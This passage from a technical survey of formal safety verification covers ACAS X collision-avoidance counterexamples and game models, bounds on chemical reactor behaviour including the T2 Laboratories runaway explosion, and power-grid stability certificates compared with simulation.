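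The developers had found this problem independently through simulation and were already working on it. In a similar case, where both aircraft had vertical speeds of 3,000 ft/min, the team inspected the table and traced much of the fault to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers began to improve that part of the system.

In other counterexamples, ACAS X waits too long to issue an advisory. With the intruder 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min, the table gives no advisory. If the ownship starts to climb during the next second, even an order to descend at 1,500 ft/min comes too late to keep the aircraft safely apart, although an immediate order to descend would have done so.

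The team also discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The developers could add a prohibitive penalty for unsafe advisories to the optimization, lower the scores of such advisories during flight, or have a separate check replace them just before they reach the pilot. The last option gives the strongest guarantee but adds a component to the system.

### Advisories that a later one can rescue

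The developers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. The analysis required the first advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer. The team ran a large number of the counterexamples through the full system, and later advisories resolved many of them.

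Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To check this, they need to know how high the ownship might be when the next advisory takes effect, as well as how low. They add upper limits on the pilot's response, typically an acceleration of g/2 and a vertical speed of 10,000 ft/min. An advisory to climb then passes if either of these plans avoids the intruder:

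- the ownship takes the lowest permitted path, then the strongest available climb, and passes above
- the ownship takes the highest permitted path, then the strongest available descent, and passes below

KeYmaera X proved that this condition also prevents near mid-air collisions. The team checked whether run 13 meets the condition under 16 combinations of delay and acceleration. The table shows the four most extreme combinations.

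| When the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories | Acceleration allowed during the delay | Counterexamples | Points where no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 1 s | almost none | 266 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 s and 7 s | almost none | 32 million | 11.6 billion |
| 0 s and 1 s | up to g/2 | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 5 s and 7 s | up to g/2 | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

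The counterexamples now make up between 0.005% and 0.14% of the 648 billion points. Most of the earlier failures therefore came from ignoring later advisories rather than from bad advice.

The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of safety on its own. In the first two rows, the count falls from 266 million to 32 million when pilots respond more slowly. Jeannin and colleagues believe this is because a delay leaves many situations with no provably safe advisory, and those situations are not counted as counterexamples. The last column shows this loss of safe advisories.

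The remaining cases matter most because a later advisory may not be able to correct them. In one, the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and 1,500 ft away, and both are descending, the intruder at 3,000 ft/min and the ownship at 2,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent ACAS X can issue is 2,500 ft/min, so the ownship cannot descend as fast as the intruder above it. They are closing horizontally at only 90 ft/s, so they stay within horizontal range of a collision for about seven seconds. If the first advisory had been not to descend, a climb could have followed and the intruder would have passed below. The team turned such cases into test encounters for the developers.

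Even these failures do not prove that a collision would happen. Platzer and Quesel showed that their braking conditions for trains were both sufficient and necessary for safety, but the conditions for aircraft are only sufficient. For example, the safeable test fixes the follow-up plan at the time of the first advisory. The real system selects the plan later, based on whether the pilot has ended up high or low, and may find a safe one that the test does not consider. Jeannin and colleagues do not estimate how many counterexamples are false alarms of this kind.

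### Turns

Drones can avoid a collision by turning as well as by climbing or descending, and a separate version of ACAS X for drones gives advice on turning. Adler and Jeannin, in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, derived a safe region for such turns. The drone follows a circular arc of less than 90 degrees and then flies straight. The safe region is everything outside the strip swept by its safety buffer.

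This result is at an earlier stage than the work on climbing and descending. It assumes that the intruder is stationary and that the drone turns immediately and at constant speed. KeYmaera X proved that the region is safe, but the paper gives only a geometric argument that the easily checked version of the region is equivalent. The region also depends on the final angle of the turn, whereas the drone version of ACAS X specifies only how fast to turn, so there is no definite region to compare with an advisory.

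Platzer's group has proved stronger results about turning, but for maneuvers it designed itself. According to its aircraft *Case Study*, the group's software found a collision in a classical "roundabout" maneuver, in which aircraft avoid each other by circling a common point. The group then designed a version that real aircraft could fly and proved it safe. It also verified controllers for any number of aircraft, including ones that arrive during a maneuver with no information about it. These proofs show that safe designs exist, but they don't test a system that an aviation authority intends to use.

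### An intruder that moves freely

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight and treated the encounter as a game between two pilots. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration first, and the intruder's pilot may then change the intruder's acceleration any number of times. The ownship's pilot goes first because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The intruder's pilot need not be hostile, and may be trying to avoid the same collision but happen to choose the same direction.

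Some limit on the intruder is still necessary, because an aircraft cannot reliably escape a more agile one. If the intruder's vertical acceleration is at most c, the winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c instead of a. The gap between the aircraft then grows at least as fast as it would with a steady intruder, so the old formula for the safe region still holds.

The pilot has to maneuver harder in exchange. Against an intruder capable of g/8, the required acceleration rises from g/4 to 3g/8. If the pilot can only manage g/4, the safe region shrinks. In the earlier example with an immediate response, gaining 100 ft on the intruder would take 7.1 seconds instead of 5.6, and the aircraft would have to start about 6,200 ft apart instead of 4,900.

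ACAS X specifies an absolute climb rate, but the game's guarantee concerns the climb rate relative to the intruder. An intruder that accelerates upward at g/8 for ten seconds will be climbing at about 2,400 ft/min. To keep gaining 1,500 ft/min on it, the ownship would have to climb at about 3,900 ft/min, well above the strongest advisory. The model limits both aircraft's accelerations but not their absolute climb rates, so the ownship may be unable to fly a strategy that wins the game.

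In another version, the intruder flies at a steady vertical speed, but its closing speed can vary between zero and a maximum. The advisory must be safe for every closing speed in that range. If the aircraft in the example are closing at 800 ft/s but could reach 1,200 ft/s, the required distance grows from 4,900 to 7,200 ft.

Slow approaches can be dangerous too. Suppose the ownship is flying level and the intruder is 5,000 ft away and 300 ft below, climbing at 5 ft/s. At a constant 800 ft/s, the intruder passes safely underneath within seven seconds. If it can slow down, it may take 40 seconds to arrive, by which time it has climbed 200 ft and the gap is only 100 ft. Starting farther away would not help, because the model sets no limit on how long the intruder can take to arrive. The model does not let the intruder turn back, and the ownship still cannot turn at all.

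Cleaveland and colleagues extended the safeable condition to an intruder that changes its vertical speed, but not to one that changes its approach. KeYmaera X took about 23 minutes to check that proof, compared with 18 seconds for the simplest version with a steady intruder.

The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot's response. Jeannin and colleagues proved that, for a steady intruder, every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids a near mid-air collision. The game version guarantees only that at least one suitable response exists, and the pilot has to find it. Cleaveland and colleagues do not compare their results with the ACAS X table, so it is unclear how many of its advisories would pass if the intruder could maneuver. Other researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table and checked them against the original safe regions, which assume a steady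 intruder.

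## Chemical reactors: computed limits on temperature and concentration

The proofs about trains and aircraft concern motion, where the equations are short and engineers can measure most of the quantities in them. A reactor's equations also contain rate constants, which determine how fast each reaction runs and which chemists may know only to within a factor of ten. Because of this uncertainty, and because the equations rarely have an exact solution, researchers use a computer to calculate a band for each concentration or temperature over time that contains every value the model allows.

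### Heat and cooling in a stirred tank

A continuous stirred tank takes in raw material, mixes it until conditions are the same throughout, and lets the product flow out. Suppose one reaction uses up a substance A and releases heat, and a jacket of coolant surrounds the tank. Two balances describe what happens:

dC/dt = (q/V)(C_in − C) − kC

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_in − T) + [HkC − U(T − T_c)]/ρc

The mass balance describes C, the concentration of A, which rises as feed flows at rate q into a volume V and falls as A reacts. The energy balance describes the temperature T. Here, HkC is the heat the reaction releases, U(T − T_c) is the heat that passes into coolant at temperature T_c, and ρc is the heat needed to warm a unit of volume by one degree.

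The danger comes from k, which grows roughly exponentially with temperature under the Arrhenius law, k = k₀e^(−E/RT), while the cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the coolant. The table shows a tank in balance at 350 K with coolant at 340 K. With E/R at 10,000 K, the reaction rate slightly more than doubles between 350 and 360 K. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the feed and keeps the concentration constant.

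| Tank temperature | Heat released (kW) | Heat removed (kW) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 66 | 50 | warms up to 350 K |
| 350 K | 100 | 100 | stays there |
| 353 K | 127 | 130 | cools back to 350 K |
| 360 K | 221 | 200 | heats up |
| 370 K | 469 | 300 | heats up faster |

The tank recovers from any temperature up to about 355.2 K. Above that, the reaction releases heat faster than cooling removes it. The temperature then climbs faster and faster, a process called thermal runaway, until the reactant runs out or the vessel fails.

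Conservation of energy gives an upper limit on the temperature without any rate constants. In a closed tank with no cooling, the temperature plus the rise that the unreacted chemicals could still cause stays constant, so the temperature cannot exceed that sum. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) uses this sum in safety proofs checked by the theorem prover from the train and aircraft studies. For a cooled tank, the limit can easily be too high to be useful. If the tank starts at 350 K and the reactant could heat it by 300 K, the limit is 650 K, but an operator who has to stay below 380 K needs a much lower one.

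The same paper verifies a controller that stops the reaction if letting it run until the next check could be dangerous. This works only for reactions that an operator can stop quickly. Another theorem in the paper assumes that temperature and concentration change very little or barely affect the reaction rate, which excludes the feedback that causes a runaway reaction.

### Following every trajectory at once

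A tighter limit must account for how fast concentrations change. *Advances in Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (Shen, 2019) uses differential inequalities, a method that gives each concentration a lower and an upper limit that change over time. The upper limit must always rise at least as fast as any trajectory touching it could rise, so no trajectory can cross it. Likewise, the lower limit must always fall at least as fast as any trajectory touching it could fall.

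The computer finds the fastest possible rise using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. A model with six chemicals becomes a system of 12 equations, which takes only a few times as long to solve as one ordinary simulation. The resulting bounds are guaranteed to contain every state the model can reach, but they are often very loose.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide because it treats repeated occurrences of a quantity as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x² − x lies between −0.25 and 0. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 because it combines the lowest value of x² with the highest value of x, and vice versa. Rewriting the expression as x(x − 1) narrows the computed range to between −1 and 0.

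The other reason is that the method can only use upright boxes. Shen gives an example with two quantities, in which x₁ falls at the rate x₂ and x₂ rises at the rate x₁. A square of starting points rotates without changing size. To enclose the tilted square, the method needs a larger upright box. It then treats the box's empty corners as possible states, so the next box must be larger still. After one full turn, the box is about 535 times as wide as the square.

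### What conservation of mass rules out

Suppose a tank holds 1 mol/L of A, which turns into B with a rate constant between 1 and 10 per second. To find an upper limit for B, the basic method uses the slowest rate to calculate how much A might be left, but the fastest rate to calculate how quickly that A could turn into B. The resulting limit approaches 10 mol/L, ten times the most B the tank could contain.

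The concentrations of A and B always add up to 1 mol/L, however fast the reaction runs. If B is at an upper limit of 0.9 mol/L, A must be at 0.1 mol/L, so B can rise by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 mol/L per second. With this correction, the upper limit for B exactly matches B's true trajectory for the fastest reaction.

*Tight, efficient bounds on the solutions of chemical kinetics models* (Scott and Barton, 2010) introduced an efficient method of computing such limits for reaction networks. A standard test case for such methods is a network of two enzymes. Enzyme F binds to a substance A and converts it to A′, and enzyme R binds to A′ and converts it back. The tank starts with 34 mol/L of A, 20 of F and 16 of R. Each of the six rate constants may be anywhere between a base value and ten times that value. The task is to bound all six concentrations (A, A′, the two free enzymes and the two bound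 pairs) for 0.04 seconds.

Without conservation laws, the upper limit for free F passes 100 mol/L within that time. A bound pair that breaks up releases an F, so a higher limit on bound pairs raises the limit on free F, which in turn allows more bound pairs. In a real tank, every F that comes free means one bound pair fewer. Three laws prevent this error:

- free and bound F always add up to 20 mol/L
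- free and bound R always add up to 16 mol/L
- A and A′, free and bound, always add up to 34 mol/L

The computer applies these laws at every step to cut impossible states out of the box. This makes the limits much tighter, though more so for some substances than others. In *Bounds on Reachable Sets Using Ordinary Differential Equations with Linear Programs Embedded*, Harwood, Scott and Barton replaced part of the interval arithmetic with small optimization problems. Their limits were at least as tight as before, but those for A′ still appeared too wide.

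Shen obtained tighter limits by adding a redundant variable, the difference between free F and free A. Binding lowers both by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference, and the uncertain binding rate drops out of that variable's equation. The computer can calculate tight limits on the difference and use them to narrow the limits on other substances. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) obtained similar limits on the same network with a newer interval method.

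Redundant variables also help when a model has no conservation law, as in many tanks with material flowing in and out. Scott (2019), in *Rapid and Accurate Uncertainty Propagation for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, applied them to a model of wastewater treatment, in which microbes grow by consuming pollutants. He combined the amounts of microbes and pollutants so that the growth rate canceled out. Over 20 days, the limits computed without redundant variables diverged, while those computed with them stayed close to simulated trajectories. The limits with redundant variables took 0.05 seconds to compute, compared with 0.007 seconds for the ordinary limits and 0.0003 seconds for a single simulation.

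The uncertainties in the wastewater model were small, however, at about 2% in three starting concentrations and 1% or less in two coefficients. The enzyme limits allow for tenfold uncertainty but cover only 0.04 seconds. Neither model includes temperature, so neither result shows how tight the limits would be for a tank at risk of thermal runaway.

### Controllers with a proved region

The usual guarantee for a reactor's controller is a region of starting states from which it always brings the reactor back to its target state. To prove this, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the function decreases along every trajectory inside one of its contour lines, a reactor that starts inside that contour stays inside it and settles at the target.

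The proved region can be much smaller than the true one. In the table above, the tank recovers from every temperature below 355.2 K. If an engineer uses the squared distance from 350 K as the Lyapunov function, its contours are symmetric, so the largest one that passes the test runs from 344.8 to 355.2 K. The hot limit is exact, but the proof does not cover a start at 340 K, which is also safe. An asymmetric function would fix this. A good function is harder to find when there are several concentrations as well as a temperature, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the size of the proved region depends strongly on the choice of function.

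The guarantee also depends on which disturbances the proof covers. If the coolant in this example warms by 0.3 K, then at every temperature the reaction releases more heat than the jacket removes. Thermal runaway then follows from any starting point, including the middle of the proved region.

Some published stability regions have no proof. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) controls a heat-releasing tank using a neural network trained to model the tank's behavior. It finds the stability region by simulating the tank from many starting states.

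Many plants use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The ordinary version assumes that the model is exact. In *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (2024), this version broke the temperature limits in a simulated chain of tanks, while two robust versions did not.

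Robust versions plan within tightened limits, so that a disturbance of a stated size cannot push the tank past the actual limits. One type, tube control, keeps the real state within a band around the planned path. *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) tested it on a tank with three heat-releasing reactions and a disturbed feed. The tube controller held the tank in its target region, but the ordinary controller did not. However, the researchers left the tightened limits out of this test, so the tank was not guaranteed to stay within the actual limits.

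In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a robust controller for a tank with four chemicals. The controller adjusts the concentration of the feed between 1.0 and 1.5 mol/L to keep each chemical between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. The guarantee covers disturbances of up to 0.001 mol/L in every half-minute step, provided the network's output never differs from the original controller's by more than 0.05 mol/L.

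To establish that condition, the researchers needed to know how sharply each controller's output can change between nearby states. They then placed about 6.4 million training points so that every state lies within 0.006 mol/L of one. With this spacing, the controllers' outputs cannot differ by more than the allowed 0.05 between points. In 16,000 test decisions, the largest difference was 0.00086, which is 58 times smaller than the limit.

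This looseness means the controller needs a larger margin, because small errors can grow from step to step. It has to plan to stay about 0.05 mol/L inside each limit nine steps ahead, which narrows the usable range for each chemical by a quarter. Most of that margin covers the network's permitted error. The final region contains 60,626 of the 194,481 grid points within the limits, or 31%. Some of the excluded states may be ones from which no controller could keep the reactor within its limits, but Alsmeier and colleagues do not estimate how many, so the true region could be a little larger or much larger.

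The certificate is also weaker than a machine-checked proof. The researchers estimated the original controller's sharpest change from 10,000 sample points and the region from a grid, and either estimate could miss an exception. Their tank stays at a constant temperature, so thermal runaway cannot occur. Adding temperature as a fifth variable would multiply the number of training points. The network is faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds per decision instead of 21, although this tank needs a decision only every 30 seconds.

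### How plants are protected in practice

Chemical plants normally rely on safety instrumented systems rather than proofs of this kind. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, covers these systems. Each has sensors, logic and valves separate from the ordinary controls. If the temperature passes a set point, the system might cut off the feed and open an emergency cooling line. It plays much the same role as the simple backup controllers that researchers pair with neural networks.

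The standard rates each of these safety functions by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. For a function that the plant rarely needs, safety integrity level 1 means an average failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level, up to 4, is ten times stricter.

Suppose an emergency valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A stuck valve goes undetected for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. If the main cooling fails once in ten years, it will fail while the valve is stuck about once in 1,000 years. This assumes that no single event causes both failures.

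A proof about a controller usually assumes that the valves work, so these ratings cover something the proofs leave out. But a rating does not show that opening the valve would be enough to stop the reaction. To determine that, engineers need to know which reactions can occur and how much heat they release.

### A reaction missing from the model

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On December 19, 2007, during the 175th batch, an operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later, the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured.

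The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) tested the recipe and found two heat-releasing reactions, according to its report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The intended one, between sodium and an organic compound, sped up sharply at about 350°F. Above 390°F, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, diglyme. In sealed test cells, this second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F per minute and the pressure by 32,000 psi per minute, and the cells burst. T2's chemist had made about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor, but never above 380°F. The owners probably did not know that the solvent reaction existed.

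If T2 had commissioned a proof, the model would have contained only the intended reaction. The equations would have had no term for sodium reacting with the solvent, so allowing a tenfold range for the intended reaction's rate constant would not have helped. The energy ceiling would also have been too low, because it would have counted the heat of only one reaction.

A proof attempt might still have revealed the danger if the specification had required the mixture to stay below 380°F, the highest temperature T2 had tested, and the model had allowed for a cooling failure. The cooling system had no backup, so a single stuck valve could have disabled it. Once the cooling failed, the intended reaction heated the mixture past 390°F, so the proof attempt should have failed.

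The pressure relief device had a related flaw. T2's engineer had sized it for the hydrogen given off in normal operation, and it opened at 400 psi. CSB concluded that a device of any size at that setting would probably have opened too late once the solvent reaction began. If the existing device had been set to open at 75 psi, it would probably have vented the tank during the intended reaction and prevented the explosion.

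*Kinetic Analysis of the Runaway Reaction Using Diglyme As a Solvent* reports that a model with two reactions worked well on CSB's test data, so the missing chemistry was not especially hard to model once someone had measured it. One of T2's design consultants had recommended a formal hazard study. CSB believes this study would likely have led to the necessary tests, but it found no evidence that T2 did one.

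Runaway reactions still destroy reactors, as in November 2024, when a 2,500-gallon reactor exploded at a caramel coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. According to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion*, a sugar ingredient had begun to decompose, and pressure rose faster than the relief system could handle.

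## Power grids: stability certificates compared with simulation

A power grid connects hundreds of generators, whereas the reactor models describe one tank or a short chain of them. A fault in one part of the grid can disturb every generator within seconds. Grid engineers mostly rely on simulation, but researchers have also proved limits on how much power a network can carry and how large a disturbance it can withstand. For some test networks, they have published both the proved limit and the simulated one.

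### Voltage angles and the swing equations

A bus is a point in the grid where generators, loads and power lines meet. The voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the voltage angle measures how far through this cycle a bus is, with 360° for a full cycle. Power flows along a line from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind. In the simplest model, which ignores energy lost in the lines and keeps the size of every voltage fixed, the flow is

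F = K sin Δ

where Δ is the angle between the two ends and K is the most the line can carry. The flow reaches K at 90°. Beyond that, a larger angle means less power.

The rotor of a generator is a heavy spinning mass. The swing equations are Newton's second law for these rotors:

M dω/dt = P − Dω − (the sum of K sin Δ over the lines at that bus)

Here ω is the rotor's speed minus the grid's normal speed, M is its inertia, D is the damping, and P is the power supplied at the bus minus the power used there. The angle at the bus grows at the rate ω.

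If a rotor gets slightly ahead of its neighbors, its lines carry away more power and it slows down again. If its lead grows too far past 90°, its lines carry away less power, so it speeds up and falls out of step with the rest of the grid. This loss of synchrony can set off cascading failures and widespread blackouts (Dörfler, Chertkov and Bullo, 2012, *Synchronization in Complex Oscillator Networks and Smart Grids*).

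Suppose a power station feeds a large grid through one line with K = 1,000 MW. It is sending 200 MW, at an angle of 11.5°, when its turbine power jumps to 600 MW. Chertkov separates three questions about such an event:

- Does a suitable operating point exist? Yes, because the line carries 600 MW at 36.9°. One exists for any power below 1,000 MW.
- Is that operating point stable? At 36.9° it is, because the grid corrects a small nudge. The line also carries 600 MW at 143.1°, but there a small nudge grows.
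- Does the rotor get there? It reaches 36.9° with speed to spare and overshoots. Without damping it swings out to 65.5° before turning back, so it stays in step.

The answers can differ. If the turbine power jumped to 900 MW instead, a stable operating point would exist, but an undamped rotor would swing past it and lose synchrony. The rotor would stay synchronized only for jumps to about 785 MW or less.

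In this model, an operating point is stable if the angle difference across every line is below 90°, because each line then acts like a spring that pulls its two ends together. Finding such a point therefore answers the first two questions together, and the tests below look for one.

### How much a network can carry

In a network without loops, the power sent and used at each bus determines the flow on every line, so an engineer only has to check that no flow exceeds K. Loops make this harder because power can take several routes.

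Suppose a station sends power to a city over a direct line and a detour through a third bus, and all three lines have K = 100 MW. Under the linear approximation, which replaces sin Δ with Δ, each line of the detour has half the angle of the direct line and carries half as much power, so the direct line carries two-thirds of the total. It reaches 100 MW when the station sends 150 MW.

In the true split, when the direct line is at 90° and carries 100 MW, each line of the detour is at 45° and carries 70.7 MW, so the station can send 170.7 MW. As the direct line approaches its limit, its flow barely increases with the angle, and the detour carries a growing share of the power.

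Dörfler, Chertkov and Bullo's test uses the linear flows, which a computer can find almost instantly even for a large grid. If every linear flow is at most sin γ times its line's K, for some angle γ below 90°, the true network should have a stable operating point where no line's angle exceeds γ. For example, if every linear flow is at most half its line's K, no angle should exceed 30°.

Dörfler and colleagues proved this for certain layouts, including networks without loops and single loops of up to four lines. For other networks their evidence is statistical. They generated 1.2 million random networks that passed the test and concluded that the prediction holds with 99.97% probability. They also constructed networks for which it fails. Chertkov, one of the test's inventors, now describes the test as a proved sufficient condition without mentioning that the proof covers only certain layouts.

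Real grids are not random networks, so Dörfler and colleagues also tried the prediction on ten standard test grids with up to 2,383 buses, each with 1,000 random variations in load and generation. It was correct every time, but this was a fairly easy test. The largest angle on any line averaged between 7° and 25°, depending on the grid, and the linear approximation is good at such angles.

Another trial stressed the RTS 96 grid by disconnecting a generator and raising the load in one region. The test predicted that a line would reach its heating limit at 22.20% extra load. In simulation, the grid lost synchrony at 22.33%.

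Chertkov's September 2026 version removes the linear approximation. In a network with loops, many different flows are possible because extra power can circulate around a loop without changing what any bus sends or receives. The linear test picks the flow with the smallest total of F²/2K over all lines. Chertkov replaces F²/2K with a function whose slope is the true angle difference across the line, arcsin(F/K). When the total of this function is smallest, the angle differences around every loop add up to zero, as they must for each bus to have a single angle.

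The new function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has only one minimum, which a computer can find reliably. If every flow at the minimum is below its line's K, a safe operating point exists. Otherwise, there is no safe operating point where the angle differences around every loop add up to zero. There may still be one where they add up to 360° around some loop. In a ring of five buses, for example, each bus can be 72° ahead of the last, and power circulates even if no bus produces or uses any. The exact test would need a separate calculation for each such pattern.

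The table compares the limits for the two-route example and for the 118-bus test network.

| Limit | Two-route example (MW) | 118-bus network (times base load) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear test | 150 | 4.36 |
| Exact test (no line reaches 90°) | 171 | 5.07 |
| Last stable state | 176 | 5.27 |

On the 118-bus network, the exact test permits 16.2% more load than the linear one, which raises the ratio of the certified limit to the numerical one from 0.83 to 0.96. The remaining gap exists because a network can be stable with a few lines past 90°, as long as the other lines keep it synchronized. In the last stable state that Chertkov found, three of the 179 lines were past 90°, the worst at 108°.

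On the 39-bus network, a simplified model of the New England grid, the exact test gives the same limit as the other test, 5.54 times the base load. The limit comes from the line between buses 6 and 31, which is the only connection between two parts of the network. The line belongs to no loop, so no circulating flow can relieve it. A second line between the two parts could raise the limit, which no better test can do.

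### An energy certificate

These tests show that a safe operating point exists, but not that the grid reaches it after a disturbance. For that, Chertkov uses an energy argument that goes back to much older work on grids. With one line, it starts from the energy

W = ½Mω² − PΔ − K cos Δ

The first term is the energy of motion and the other two are potential energy. By the swing equation, the first term changes at the rate ω(P − Dω − K sin Δ), and the other two together change at the rate ω(K sin Δ − P). These rates add up to −Dω², so the total energy never increases.

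The energy can therefore serve as a Lyapunov function, as in the reactor proofs. If a rotor starts inside a boundary set at 90° on either side, and its energy is below the lowest potential energy anywhere on that boundary, it can never reach the boundary. Damping eventually makes it settle at the only operating point inside.

In the jump to 600 MW, the rotor starts 85 units of energy above the new operating point. The lowest point of the boundary is 244 units above it, so the jump is safe. The largest jump that passes this test is to about 715 MW, or 91% of the 785 MW that an undamped rotor could survive. The test's limit is lower because the boundary is set at 90°, and a rotor can swing somewhat past 90° and still return.

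The same argument applies to a whole network, with the energies of all rotors and lines added together. The hard part is finding the lowest-energy point on the boundary. Older methods searched for a particular unstable state, with no guarantee of finding the right one. Chertkov shows that the potential energy is convex as long as the angle across every line stays within ±90°. A computer can therefore fix the angle across one line at +90° or −90°, find the lowest energy over all other angles, and repeat for every line. The 39-bus network has 46 lines, so it needs at most 92 searches, two per line.

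The certificate holds for any positive amount of damping, which is useful because damping is the least reliable number in the model.

### A sudden loss of load

Chertkov tested the certificate on the 39-bus network at four times its base load. In each test, one bus loses up to 2,724.5 MW of load, and generators simultaneously cut their total output by the same amount. The cut is spread over the generators, concentrated at one distant bus, or something in between. The table gives the largest loss that the certificate allows and the largest for which no line reached 90° in simulation.

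| Share of the cut concentrated at one bus | Certified loss (MW) | Simulated limit (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,035 | 2,724 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1,751 | 2,724 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 1,442 | 2,585 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 1,186 | 2,442 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 991 | 2,313 | 0.43 |

In every row, a safe operating point exists for the entire loss, so the previous kind of test does not distinguish between the rows. Concentrating the cut lowers the simulated limit by 15% and the certified limit by about half. An engineer using only the certificate would correctly conclude that spreading the cut is safer, but would greatly overestimate how much safer it is.

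The ratios probably make the certified limits look closer to the grid's real limits than they are. In the first two rows, the simulated grid survived the loss of the entire block, so its real limit may be higher. The simulations also counted a run as a failure once the angle across any line reached 90°, although the grid might have recovered.

Much of the looseness probably comes from comparing the network's total energy with the lowest point of the boundary, as if all the energy could go into pushing the weakest line to 90°. That does happen when there is only one line, but in a network with 46 lines, much of the energy goes into other swings. The certificate also doesn't account for damping.

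None of these figures is a safe limit for a real grid. In the model, the lines lose no energy and the voltages are fixed, and Chertkov chose the inertia and damping for the demonstration. Cutting generation instantly is also optimistic, since real generators take time to respond. Chertkov therefore regards a failed certificate under these conditions as a strong warning, but does not treat a successful one as a guarantee when generators respond with a delay.

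Althoff (2022), in *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems*, gives a related reason why engineers hardly use energy methods in practice. Suitable energy functions are available only for simplified models, which may not resemble the real grid. The methods also show only that the grid eventually settles, not that voltage and frequency stay within their limits in the meantime.

### Following every trajectory

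Engineers can answer that last question with reachable sets, which also work with more realistic equations. In *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, Althoff computed these sets for standard 14-bus and 30-bus networks, using a model with line losses and changing voltages. The method divides time into short steps. In each step, it replaces the equations with linear ones and adds a bound on the resulting error to keep the result sound.

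In the main test, the largest power station drops off the grid for 0.03 seconds and then reconnects. The starting states cover a range of rotor angles, speeds and torques. For the 30-bus network, the computation proved that the system returns to this range within 4.4 seconds from every starting state. The computation took about 24 minutes, and a newer version took under seven.

Simulating only the extreme combinations of the network's 18 starting values would take 262,144 runs, or about four and a half days at 1.5 seconds each. That still would not prove stability, because the worst case in a grid may lie between the extremes.

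Random simulations fill most of the computed sets, and Althoff describes the excess as marginal for most variables. The excess depends on how the computation handles connections between regions. When the 14-bus network was split into two halves and a set was computed for each, the sets exploded in size after 0.27 seconds. The computation for each half had to allow for any voltage and angle in the other half's range, including combinations that would make the grid oscillate. The same error spoils simple interval bounds for reactors. Althoff avoided it by keeping the grid whole and splitting only the calculation of the linearization error.

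The method can also fail near the edge of stability. From the middle of the starting range, the 14-bus network could survive an outage of up to 0.323 seconds. When Althoff computed the reachable set for an outage of that length, the set grew without limit after the station reconnected. Some trajectories from the starting range returned to normal and others settled in a different state, so no small set could contain them all. The outage in the main test was less than a tenth as long. Althoff recommends shortening the outage step by step until the proof succeeds, but does not report how close to 0.323 seconds the outage can be for the proof to succeed.

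Albustami and colleagues added a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's commands as little as possible when voltage or frequency approaches its limit. They then computed reachable sets for the grid together with its filter. They certified only mild load changes, in which the load rises by 2% in less than a second and may differ from the forecast by about 1%.

| Network and quantity | Permitted range | Width of the computed range at the end | Smallest margin to the limit |
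|---|---|---|---|
| Four-generator network, voltage | 0.95 to 1.05 of nominal | 0.042 to 0.052 | 0.013 |
| 39-bus network, frequency | ±0.5 Hz | 0.107 to 0.117 Hz | 0.400 Hz |

The computed frequency range is well within the permitted range, but the computed voltage range takes up about half of the permitted one after a very small disturbance. All 50 random simulations in each case stayed inside the computed ranges, but this does not show how much wider those ranges are than they need to be.

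The researchers first planned to allow any load change whose rate of change, and the higher derivatives of that rate, stayed within fixed limits. But over 1.5 seconds, these limits permit a change of about 4,000 times the normal load. No grid could be safe under that assumption, so they allowed only load changes close to the forecast.

The method could not guarantee safety under larger disturbances. When the load on the 39-bus network rose by 20% in two seconds, the simulated voltage collapsed without the filter. With the filter, the grid survived, but the generators' controls were not strong enough to keep all voltages within the permitted range, so a proof of safety was impossible. Two generator buses were outside the range even before the disturbance, so the filter did not supervise them. For a 140-bus network, the preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical time.

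Faster methods exist for simpler models. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) computes several seconds of reachable states for a modified 39-bus network in about 0.1 seconds. It uses a reduced linear model, so the result does not bound the states reachable under the full nonlinear equations.

### Certified costs

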